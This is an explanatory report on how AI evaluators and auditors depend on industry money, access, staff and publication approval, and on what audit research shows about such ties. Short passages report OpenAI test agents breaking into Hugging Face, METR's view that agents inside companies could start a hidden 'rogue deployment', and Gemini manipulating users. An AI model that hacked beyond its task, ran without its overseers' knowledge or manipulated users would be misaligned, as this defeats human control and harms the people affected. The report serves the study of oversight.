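# The independence of AI evaluators and regulators from industry money

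## What is external oversight of AI, and in what ways can it be dependent?

External oversight of AI is the testing and inspection of AI models, and of the companies that build them, by people outside those companies. Most of it concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer knows far more about such a system than anyone else. Customers, insurers and governments see the product and whatever the developer chooses to publish about it, often in a system card, a report on testing and safety released with the model. An outside overseer gives them a second account to compare with the developer's.

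AI companies mostly submit to external oversight by choice. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House pledge in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and a body can be independent of a company in some respects but dependent on it in others.

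In a hypothetical case, a company called Calder has trained a model, Tern, and wants to release it in six weeks. Tern writes software very well, so people at Calder worry that it might help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computer network.

### Who checks a model

Calder's own safety team is the first to examine Tern. Its members have the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), the training records, and colleagues who can explain both. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recognizes this advantage of self-assessment and describes internal evaluation as more mature at the time than external evaluation. It also warns that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. Brundage and colleagues attribute the problem to the company's structure,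 because the firm that wants speed and market share also decides whether its product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

Calder can also hire a contractor, such as a security firm that attacks Tern for a week. The contractor brings skills and an outside perspective, but it works to Calder's brief, and only Calder receives its report unless the contract provides otherwise.

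Other bodies have no commercial stake in the release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Transluce is an independent research lab that builds open technology for understanding AI systems. Apollo Research is harder to classify. It evaluates AI systems as an outside specialist but generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

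Public bodies also evaluate AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates advanced models and researches how to evaluate them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The US government recently renamed it, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of the literature still uses CAISI. The two institutes sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test of whether a model, given a software vulnerability, can develop a complete working attack on it.

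One body may write a test and another may run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible developers: a government, a government working with a contractor, an outside group funded by a grant, or an AI company. If Calder wrote the hacking test, a nonprofit that runs it on Tern still relies on Calder's idea of what to look for.

People in the field disagree about how much of the checking outsiders should do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes outside assessment as something firms use "where appropriate" to confirm their safety claims or supplement their expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally, as well as the model.

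### Evaluation, audit and regulation

An evaluation measures something without judging whether the result is acceptable. For example, an evaluator might test Tern on 50 simulated hospital networks and find that it breaks into 12 of them. Other evaluations look for bad behaviour, such as lying to users, or examine a company's safety procedures.

An audit needs a standard to check against. Suppose Calder has publicly promised to put a filter against hacking requests on any model that breaks into more than a fifth of the test networks. Tern's rate is 24%, so the promise applies. An auditor would establish whether the filter exists and works, whether the 50 trials used the version of Tern that customers will get, and whether anyone left out a worse set of trials. The auditor would then formally conclude whether Calder kept its promise. Without a promise, an industry standard or a law to check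 Tern against, the auditor could not reach a conclusion. NTIA accordingly notes that independent evaluations presented as audits will require criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much trust an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor has checked enough to rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible, so any auditor of frontier AI today has to trust much of what the company says.

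A regulator can have the legal power to forbid the release of Tern, demand its weights, or fine Calder. The European Commission has powers of this kind under the European Union's AI Act. In a comment on draft rules for using them, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomes a list that includes model weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. No evaluator can insist on such access. NPR reports that no law yet requires developers to use outside evaluators; the AI Act only recommends it.

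A public body can be an evaluator without being a regulator. Leading companies work with CAISI voluntarily, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release. NIST announced these agreements as "industry collaborations". In the Tern case, CAISI would be an evaluator, even though it is part of a government.

### Conflicts of interest, and bias without dishonesty

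A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that gives an overseer a reason to report something other than what it found. Suppose that Ines, a tester at a nonprofit, owns shares in Calder. While she works on hospital scheduling software, the conflict is potential, because nothing she is judging can move the share price. It becomes actual when she joins the team that tests Tern. Neither kind of conflict means that she will misreport her findings. She may report every break-in even if her shares fall as a result. Apollo Research requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to stand aside from the evaluation of that company.

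Real ties can be harder to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large firms. NPR calls this a potential conflict and adds that the companies' press releases did not address it. Under the distinction above, the conflict is actual if the evaluators, or the managers who decide their careers, stand to gain from that business relationship.

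Pointing out a conflict of interest should not be taken as an accusation of lying, because a conflict can bias an honest person's judgement. The evaluation of Tern involves dozens of judgement calls, such as whether a break-in counts if Tern needed one hint, whether to spend the last two days on harder networks or on rechecking the easy ones, and whether to call the risk "moderate" or "limited". Suppose ten of these calls are independent and so close that a neutral team would settle each in Calder's favour half the time. The chance that six or more go Calder's way is then about 38%. If a wish to stay on good terms with Calder raises the probability on each call from 50% to 60%, that chance rises to about 63%, yet a reviewer who examined any single call would find nothing to object to.

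In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, METR states that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. Its staff had a relatively high bar for contesting a company's redactions. In some cases they held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers may well agree with each of those choices. But the choices favoured the companies, though they required neither a fee nor a false statement.

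### Four kinds of dependence

Money is the tie people think of first. If Calder pays a contractor that hopes for another job next year, the contractor may lose that job by writing a harsh report. Payment can also come in kind. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units by which companies meter use of their models. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Working for free also has a drawback. The nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges because free work subsidises private firms. If donors pay for the evaluation of Tern, they are covering part of Calder's quality control.

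An evaluator needs access to a model to test it, so it can depend on the developer even when the developer pays it nothing. Calder might only let an evaluator send Tern questions and read the replies, or it might also share Tern's written reasoning, its weights, the training records and the engineers' diaries. Calder decides how much access to give and when. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This dependence shrinks when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download. CAISI, for instance, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in that form in June 2026. Evaluators can examine a downloaded model without the company's permission, but the download doesn't show them how the company behaves.

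Expertise and staff also tie overseers to the industry, though less visibly. The people best able to test Tern could also work for Calder, which may pay them more. Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the pay AI companies offer makes it harder for METR to recruit. People also leave the companies and bring their knowledge to overseers. Miles Brundage was a policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A former employee may keep loyalties or grievances that would bias a report for or against the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits, in either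 direction. Overseers also use expertise from people who still work at AI companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed under a partnership with CAISI.

An overseer must also be free to publish what it finds, but Calder might have the right to approve the text, redact passages, or delay the report until Tern is on sale. METR's earlier agreements with companies required it to submit certain reports for approval. For the 2026 assessment, the companies gave up that right over the public report, but each could still redact its own non-public information and could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. A government can also control what an overseer publishes. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI,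 a publicly funded body, has stopped publishing its research.

An overseer can have one of these dependences without the others. Fenwick, an invented nonprofit funded by donations, takes no money from Calder, but it has access to Tern only with Calder's permission and has agreed to let Calder approve its report. Rook, a commercial testing firm, takes a fee from Calder under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. A government institute is funded by taxes and publishes freely, but half its testers used to work at Calder, and it cannot compel Calder to hand over Tern. Rook is the only one of the three that Calder pays, but if Tern fails its tests, Calder can block Fenwick's report and not Rook's. Rook's fee still gives it a reason to soften what it writes, so neither Rook nor Fenwick is simply more independent than the other.

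### Ways to pay for oversight, and regulatory capture

Suppose a thorough audit of Tern costs $500,000. Under the company-pays model, Calder invites bids, chooses an auditor and pays the bill. Calder has power over the auditor because it chose the firm and can choose a different one next year.

A pooled levy removes both. It is a compulsory charge on all the companies in an industry, paid into a fund that someone else spends on oversight. Calder and its rivals might each owe a small share of their revenue, and the fund's managers would choose who audits Tern. The industry's money still covers the cost, but Calder cannot withhold its share from an auditor it dislikes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something similar, an AI Assessment Fund to which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would contribute first. This fund would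 pool the companies' money, but it would not be a levy unless a law made the contributions compulsory. Without such a law, each company could stop paying.

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body from general taxation. Calder contributes only as a taxpayer, and elected politicians hold the power to cut the budget. Philanthropy, which now funds much of the nonprofit work, fits none of the three models, and its donors hold the power to cut that funding.

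Any of these arrangements could end in regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A conflict of interest concerns a particular person or body making a particular judgement, and a colleague without the tie can often take over the case. Capture affects a whole institution, and it can set in even when no official has anything to declare. For example, a regulator's staff might take no bribes and own no shares in Calder, but speak to its engineers every day and to hospital managers once a year. They could come to regard Calder's release dates as fixed and write their rules around the tests that Calder already runs.

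A government body can have a duty to help an industry without being captured by it. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An elected administration gave CAISI these instructions openly, and CAISI does not regulate anyone. The critics in the Associated Press account worry instead that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry.

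## Who pays for outside evaluation of AI models today?

Outside evaluators run about a third of the tests that AI developers cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the body that ran it and that body's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves roughly 166 run by outside evaluators, or about two per system card.

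The same outside bodies help evaluate models from different developers, and some take money from a developer whose model they help evaluate. Most of the visible funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The observed concentration is significantly greater than it would be if funders picked evaluators at random.

These numbers cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so they would miss a secret fee. They also count a short quiz the same as a month of attempted break-ins. Developers decide what goes into a system card. METR published its 2026 assessment of agents inside four AI companies as a separate report, so the count would include it only if a system card cited it. The mapping is therefore better evidence of who appears in developers' documents than of how much outside testing happens.

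### Fees and free credits

METR does not charge the companies it evaluates, but Apollo Research and FAR.AI do. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI caps developers' share at 10% of its annual revenue. If every developer cancelled at once, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income, which would hurt but probably not close it.

Anthropic will pay for the Accenture evaluators who are to work inside the company. It defended this by citing the urgency of the work, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). Anthropic is also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which plan to test parts of the same arrangement with their own funds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

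The free model use that METR accepts can be worth a lot of money. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation but gave it free credits for running OpenAI's models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

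METR could not spend those credits on salaries or rent, so nobody's job depended on them. But they were worth about 3% of all the contributions METR received in 2024, and METR used them on a single investigation by two employees and a contractor. Without the credits, METR would have had to raise the money first or run fewer experiments. A company that gives credits can therefore influence how much testing an evaluator does.

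### Donors, including employees of AI companies

Donations cover most of METR's costs. Contributions to METR totaled $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For instance, in October 2024 METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative. That is more than the year's total contributions, so METR must have recorded some of the money later.

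Even allowing for this, METR's funding has grown quickly. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. With $71 million in commitments, it has little need for fees from developers.

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Transluce is a nonprofit that also seeks donations. Developers have used its tools to align frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, so it has a working relationship with companies whether or not they pay it.

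AI company employees are another possible source of donations. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from them, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, its rule is now stricter, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to argue for outside audits, accepts donations from AI company employees. It had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target around its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage described the employees who gave as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, but employees who own shares in their company can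 lose money when an audit goes badly. METR's earlier limit would have let it depend on such people for almost half its budget. The conflict is milder at AVERI because donors have less reason to interfere with a general argument for audits than with an evaluation of their own employer.

Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a different interest. A business that insures AI risks would gain from reliable audits, and perhaps from rules requiring them. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they write policies for companies that rely on AI.

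### Investors and other customers

Investors want a return, so an evaluator that takes investment has to grow. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, is also for-profit.

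Apollo Research began with philanthropic support, including a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 it moved towards the commercial model, announcing that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. Investors led by the firm 50Y provided the first round of funding, mainly to build products. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

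Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes its product, Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo is first seeking customers that build or use the most advanced agents. It could therefore evaluate a developer's models while also selling that developer software.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Suppose that Rook, the invented testing firm, charges Calder $200,000 to evaluate Tern, and also sells a monitoring tool that Calder might license for $2 million a year. A harsh report would put at risk annual revenue worth ten times the evaluation fee. If Rook disclosed only the fee, readers would miss most of the conflict of interest.

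Apollo Research has tried to protect itself against pressure from investors by reserving some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI. He held one of three seats at the time of the announcement. A mission director can object if the company starts to favour its customers' interests, but outsiders can't yet judge how often directors will object or whether their objections will prevail.

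A business tie can also bias an evaluation even when everyone acts in good faith. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) looked at companies such as Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and also ranked their models. If the same people write the training data and grade the results, a model trained on their data may score higher with them than with other graders.

Bansal and Maini tested this by simulation, using GPT-4o in place of one data company's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of the same small model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the answers they preferred. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its answers in 50.7% of cases, while Claude preferred the copy trained on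 its answers in 60.9%. The copy trained on Claude's answers would therefore have won comfortably on one company's leaderboard and lost narrowly on the other's, though neither company had cheated. Because the simulation used a single pair of language models instead of human graders, it cannot establish how large the effect is at a real company. It does show that a ban on leaking test questions would not remove the bias.

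### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for its development and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not say so at first. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test by its o3 model, and confirmed the extent of OpenAI's access in January 2025. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder.

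The late disclosure affected what readers could conclude from a score. Suppose Calder pays for a test of 300 problems and sees 250 of them. If Tern solves 30% of those 250 but only 10% of the 50 that Calder never saw, the higher score is more likely to come from training on the test than from skill. Readers would know to compare the two scores only once they learned that Calder had seen the 250. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems, according to Besiroglu, but outsiders had no way to check.

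Epoch responded by disclosing more, and it kept working for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* commits it to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. The page lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, later work for OpenAI on an audit of the benchmark's data, and model evaluations in 2025 for Google DeepMind and xAI. Before taking on such work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it does not subsidise its partners. It may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off the list.

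These changes deal with the secrecy. A reader can now discount a score on a test that the developer paid for, and a mathematician can decide whether to contribute. Epoch still has a reason to keep its paying partners happy. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that they would gain value when its work mattered most. Epoch discloses these investments, but its savings still rise when the industry it measures does well.

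### Donors with stakes in AI companies

An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't depend on fees, but it can become dependent on one donor. The donations with stated amounts on Epoch's list total about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Its latest grant, in October 2026, was $22.7 million. These figures leave out small donations and paid projects, but the other listed donors together could not replace Coefficient Giving.

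Some of the largest donors to evaluators have also invested in AI companies. Coefficient Giving draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the other investors. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, gave METR another $548,000 that year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, supports both Epoch and METR.

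A donor who still holds a stake in Anthropic loses money if an evaluator damages the company's reputation, and may gain if it damages OpenAI's. This can influence the evaluator even if the donor never interferes, because a director who knows who funds the evaluator may decide that a report on Anthropic needs another month of checking. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees does not cover investors, though an early investor may own far more of a company than most of its engineers do.

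The risk depends on the donor's share of the budget. Tallinn's $548,000 is less than 1% of the commitments METR announced in 2026, so METR could lose his funding without much trouble. Epoch could not lose Coefficient Giving's as easily. The motive for an investment matters too, since some people invest in an AI company hoping to make it safer and planning to give away the profits. Readers can check a donor's shareholdings, if the donor publishes them, but not the motive behind them.

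Reliance on a few donors may also make an evaluator's income unsteady. Redwood Research, whose employee worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, which it paid from its reserves. A nonprofit may record a large grant in one year and spend it over several, so the drop in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that Redwood was in financial trouble.

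### Do worried donors reward alarming findings?

Many donors to AI evaluation give because they think AI is dangerous. An evaluator that depends on them might learn that it gets grants for frightening results but not for dull ones. Its director could choose the experiments most likely to produce a frightening result and put the worst number in the headline.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that the incentives already favour dramatic results. He says the press and social media spread them, and a headline about a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials draws almost as much attention as one about 50%. Developers can also benefit, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises its ability. Leicht adds that the same donors often support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect lobbying for their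 sister organisations' income. He would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with no policy agenda, hired by government institutes and civil society groups. That would separate the people who run tests from the people who call for them, but the institutes and groups would still need enough funding to buy the tests.

A grant from Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, shows why it is hard to settle whether donors reward evaluators for alarming results. Founders Pledge explained the $500,000 grant to a FAR.AI team partly by citing the team's finding that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. That result does seem to have helped the team win the money. But Founders Pledge also reports that Google then cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, and a sensible donor might well pay for an improvement like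 that. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know how the same donors treat evaluators who find nothing wrong, and donors seldom publish the applications they reject.

METR's best answer is that it shows donors a range of results, not all of them alarming. Its appeal for donations features a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) told donors that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also said that agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which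 would have been an easy way to alarm donors.

These reassuring findings are evidence that METR doesn't tell donors only what will frighten them, but they don't rule out a milder bias. METR then predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, which gives donors a reason to keep paying. The prediction may be correct, and METR had to publish it if it believed it. Still, a finding that made METR's own work seem less urgent would be a stronger test of its independence.

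Some people who worry about AI think that evaluators are too lenient. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies proceed until somebody demonstrates that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to demonstrate that it is safe. An evaluator that needs both worried donors and cooperative companies could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being lenient with the company that gave it access, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that evaluators are balanced. METR's Hugging Face report describes about 700 agents joining an attack, and it also praises OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent" by allowing the investigation. Both judgements may be right, but they are also the ones these pressures would favour, and a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the pressures influenced them.

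## What happens to findings when the inspected company pays the inspector?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration, claims that oversight independent of an industry's expertise and funding has "been proven to discover more, and more significant, risks and inaccuracies". The paper adds that this is especially true in complex settings with vague standards, which is a fair description of AI, and uses the claim to support mandatory fees on AI companies. Another passage is more cautious, referring to oversight that is "not heavily dependent" on the industry. Both passages cite the same two studies.

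*Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) examines accountants who sold other services to the companies they audited. Before a 2002 US law, audits were worse when the client was going to buy much more of these services the following year. This supports the claim that money from the inspected company can make oversight worse. But earlier research had generally found no harm from the service fees auditors were already receiving, and the study does not test whether reliance on industry expertise makes oversight worse.

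The other study, *Is mandated independence necessary for audit quality?* (Jamal and Sunder, 2011), compared the eBay prices of baseball cards with and without a certificate from a grading firm. Some of these firms were independent, while others were deeply involved in selling other services to the same market. The less independent firms graded more strictly, and buyers paid a larger premium for the cards those firms had certified. If anything, this result counts against the institute's claim.

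*Regulation, Competition and Independence in a Certification Society* (Sunder and Jamal, 2006), an earlier working paper, helps explain the result. People who bought certification were willing to pay more for stricter grading and earned a higher net return from it, so graders could win business by being strict.

Calder, the invented developer, would have the same reason to hire a strict auditor for its model Tern if customers paid more for a strictly tested model. They might not, because a software company that licenses Tern doesn't bear the cost when someone uses Tern to break into a hospital. The policy analyst Keller Scholl similarly argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product, because neither they nor the developer would bear the full cost of an accident.

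The institute's claim may still be true, but these two studies don't prove it. Other studies come closer to testing it, and they are easier to judge once you understand the auditor's incentives.

### What silence and honesty cost an auditor

Suppose Calder's auditor discovers that the promised filter against hacking requests doesn't work. The auditor hopes to earn $10 million from Calder in future years. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that Calder will take this work elsewhere, an expected loss of $5 million. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the fault will come to light and the auditor will have to pay a $40 million penalty, an expected loss of $2 million. The auditor therefore does better financially by staying silent, even though the penalty is four times as large as the fees.

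Real penalties can be much smaller than that. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. With the same 5% chance of discovery, that fine would add about $37,000 to the expected cost of silence. An auditor can also lose its reputation, as Arthur Andersen did when its customers left after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had audited. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided letting large accounting firms fail because so few remain.

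If a public body assigns Calder's auditor each year and Calder has no say, a harsh report no longer affects the auditor's chance of future work. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor nothing, while staying silent still costs $2 million, so the auditor does better by reporting it. This holds even if the arrangement is imperfect, as long as the chance of losing the $10 million by reporting is below 20%, since 0.2 × $10 million is $2 million.

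In this calculation, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. Calder could cover the whole cost through a fixed charge without changing the result, as long as it could not withhold the money after a bad report. Frequent checks could also make honesty the better choice, even if Calder still chose the auditor. If someone rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, silence would cost $8 million and honesty $5 million.

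An auditor that Calder cannot dismiss can still accept a secret payment, though, and anything above $2 million would make silence worthwhile. With the more frequent checks, Calder would have to offer more than $8 million. An assigned auditor might also skip the testing and invent results if its fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Assignment, checks and an adequate fee therefore work better together than separately.

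This reasoning assumes that the auditor only compares costs. Many auditors would report the fault even at a loss to themselves, and some would go easy on Calder without noticing. Only evidence about real auditors can show how much the incentives matter.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid.

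The regulator had to recertify these auditors every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

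The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
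- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the pollution again, covering a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare those auditors' reports with the actual pollution. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particulate matter (fine solids such as soot) in their boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. An auditor who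 wants to help a client without attracting attention might choose numbers in that band.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this overstatement by about 80%. But auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

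Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system had just attracted more honest firms. The extra income can't explain the change either, since a firm that earned more from one group of plants could have spent the money on better work in both.

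About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Those plants' long records of violations gave Duflo and colleagues reason to think the high readings were genuine.

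The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Similarly, an honest report on Tern would change Calder's behaviour only if a regulator, a customer or an insurer acted on it.

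The trial shows that the whole package caused auditors to report more truthfully. As Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking payment out of the plants' hands, because no plant received that change alone. They have some weaker evidence about the other parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. There were also tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system once the colleges had rechecked one of their clients, perhaps because the firms realised that someone might check those plants too. Both findings concern checks and rewards for accuracy, so they leave open whether central payment was also essential.

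The evidence from Gujarat does not support a simple preference for accredited auditors, although *Safe before sale* ranks accredited third-party audits above those a company commissions. The regulator had certified the Gujarat auditors, but they misreported widely while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

If the package were applied to AI, its checks would work best for recorded tests that another team can rerun, and less well for judgements such as whether a risk is "moderate". Pollution auditors measured a known quantity against a legal limit, and the colleges repeated the measurement with the same procedure, usually within a couple of weeks. But if a second team tested Tern and found more ways to break into a network, it might simply be more skilled than the original evaluator. AI is easier to check in another respect, because Calder could preserve the exact version of Tern that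 the evaluator tested, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

Gujarat could also punish a plant for submitting no audit, though around 30% of the plants in each group submitted none in a typical year. Pollution fell less among the plants that submitted audits than in the whole sample, which suggests that under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. AI developers can refuse an outside audit much more easily, so honest auditors might never see the models that most need checking.

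### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The agencies once depended on fees from investors. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, a bond could have one rating that its issuer had paid for and another that investors had paid for.

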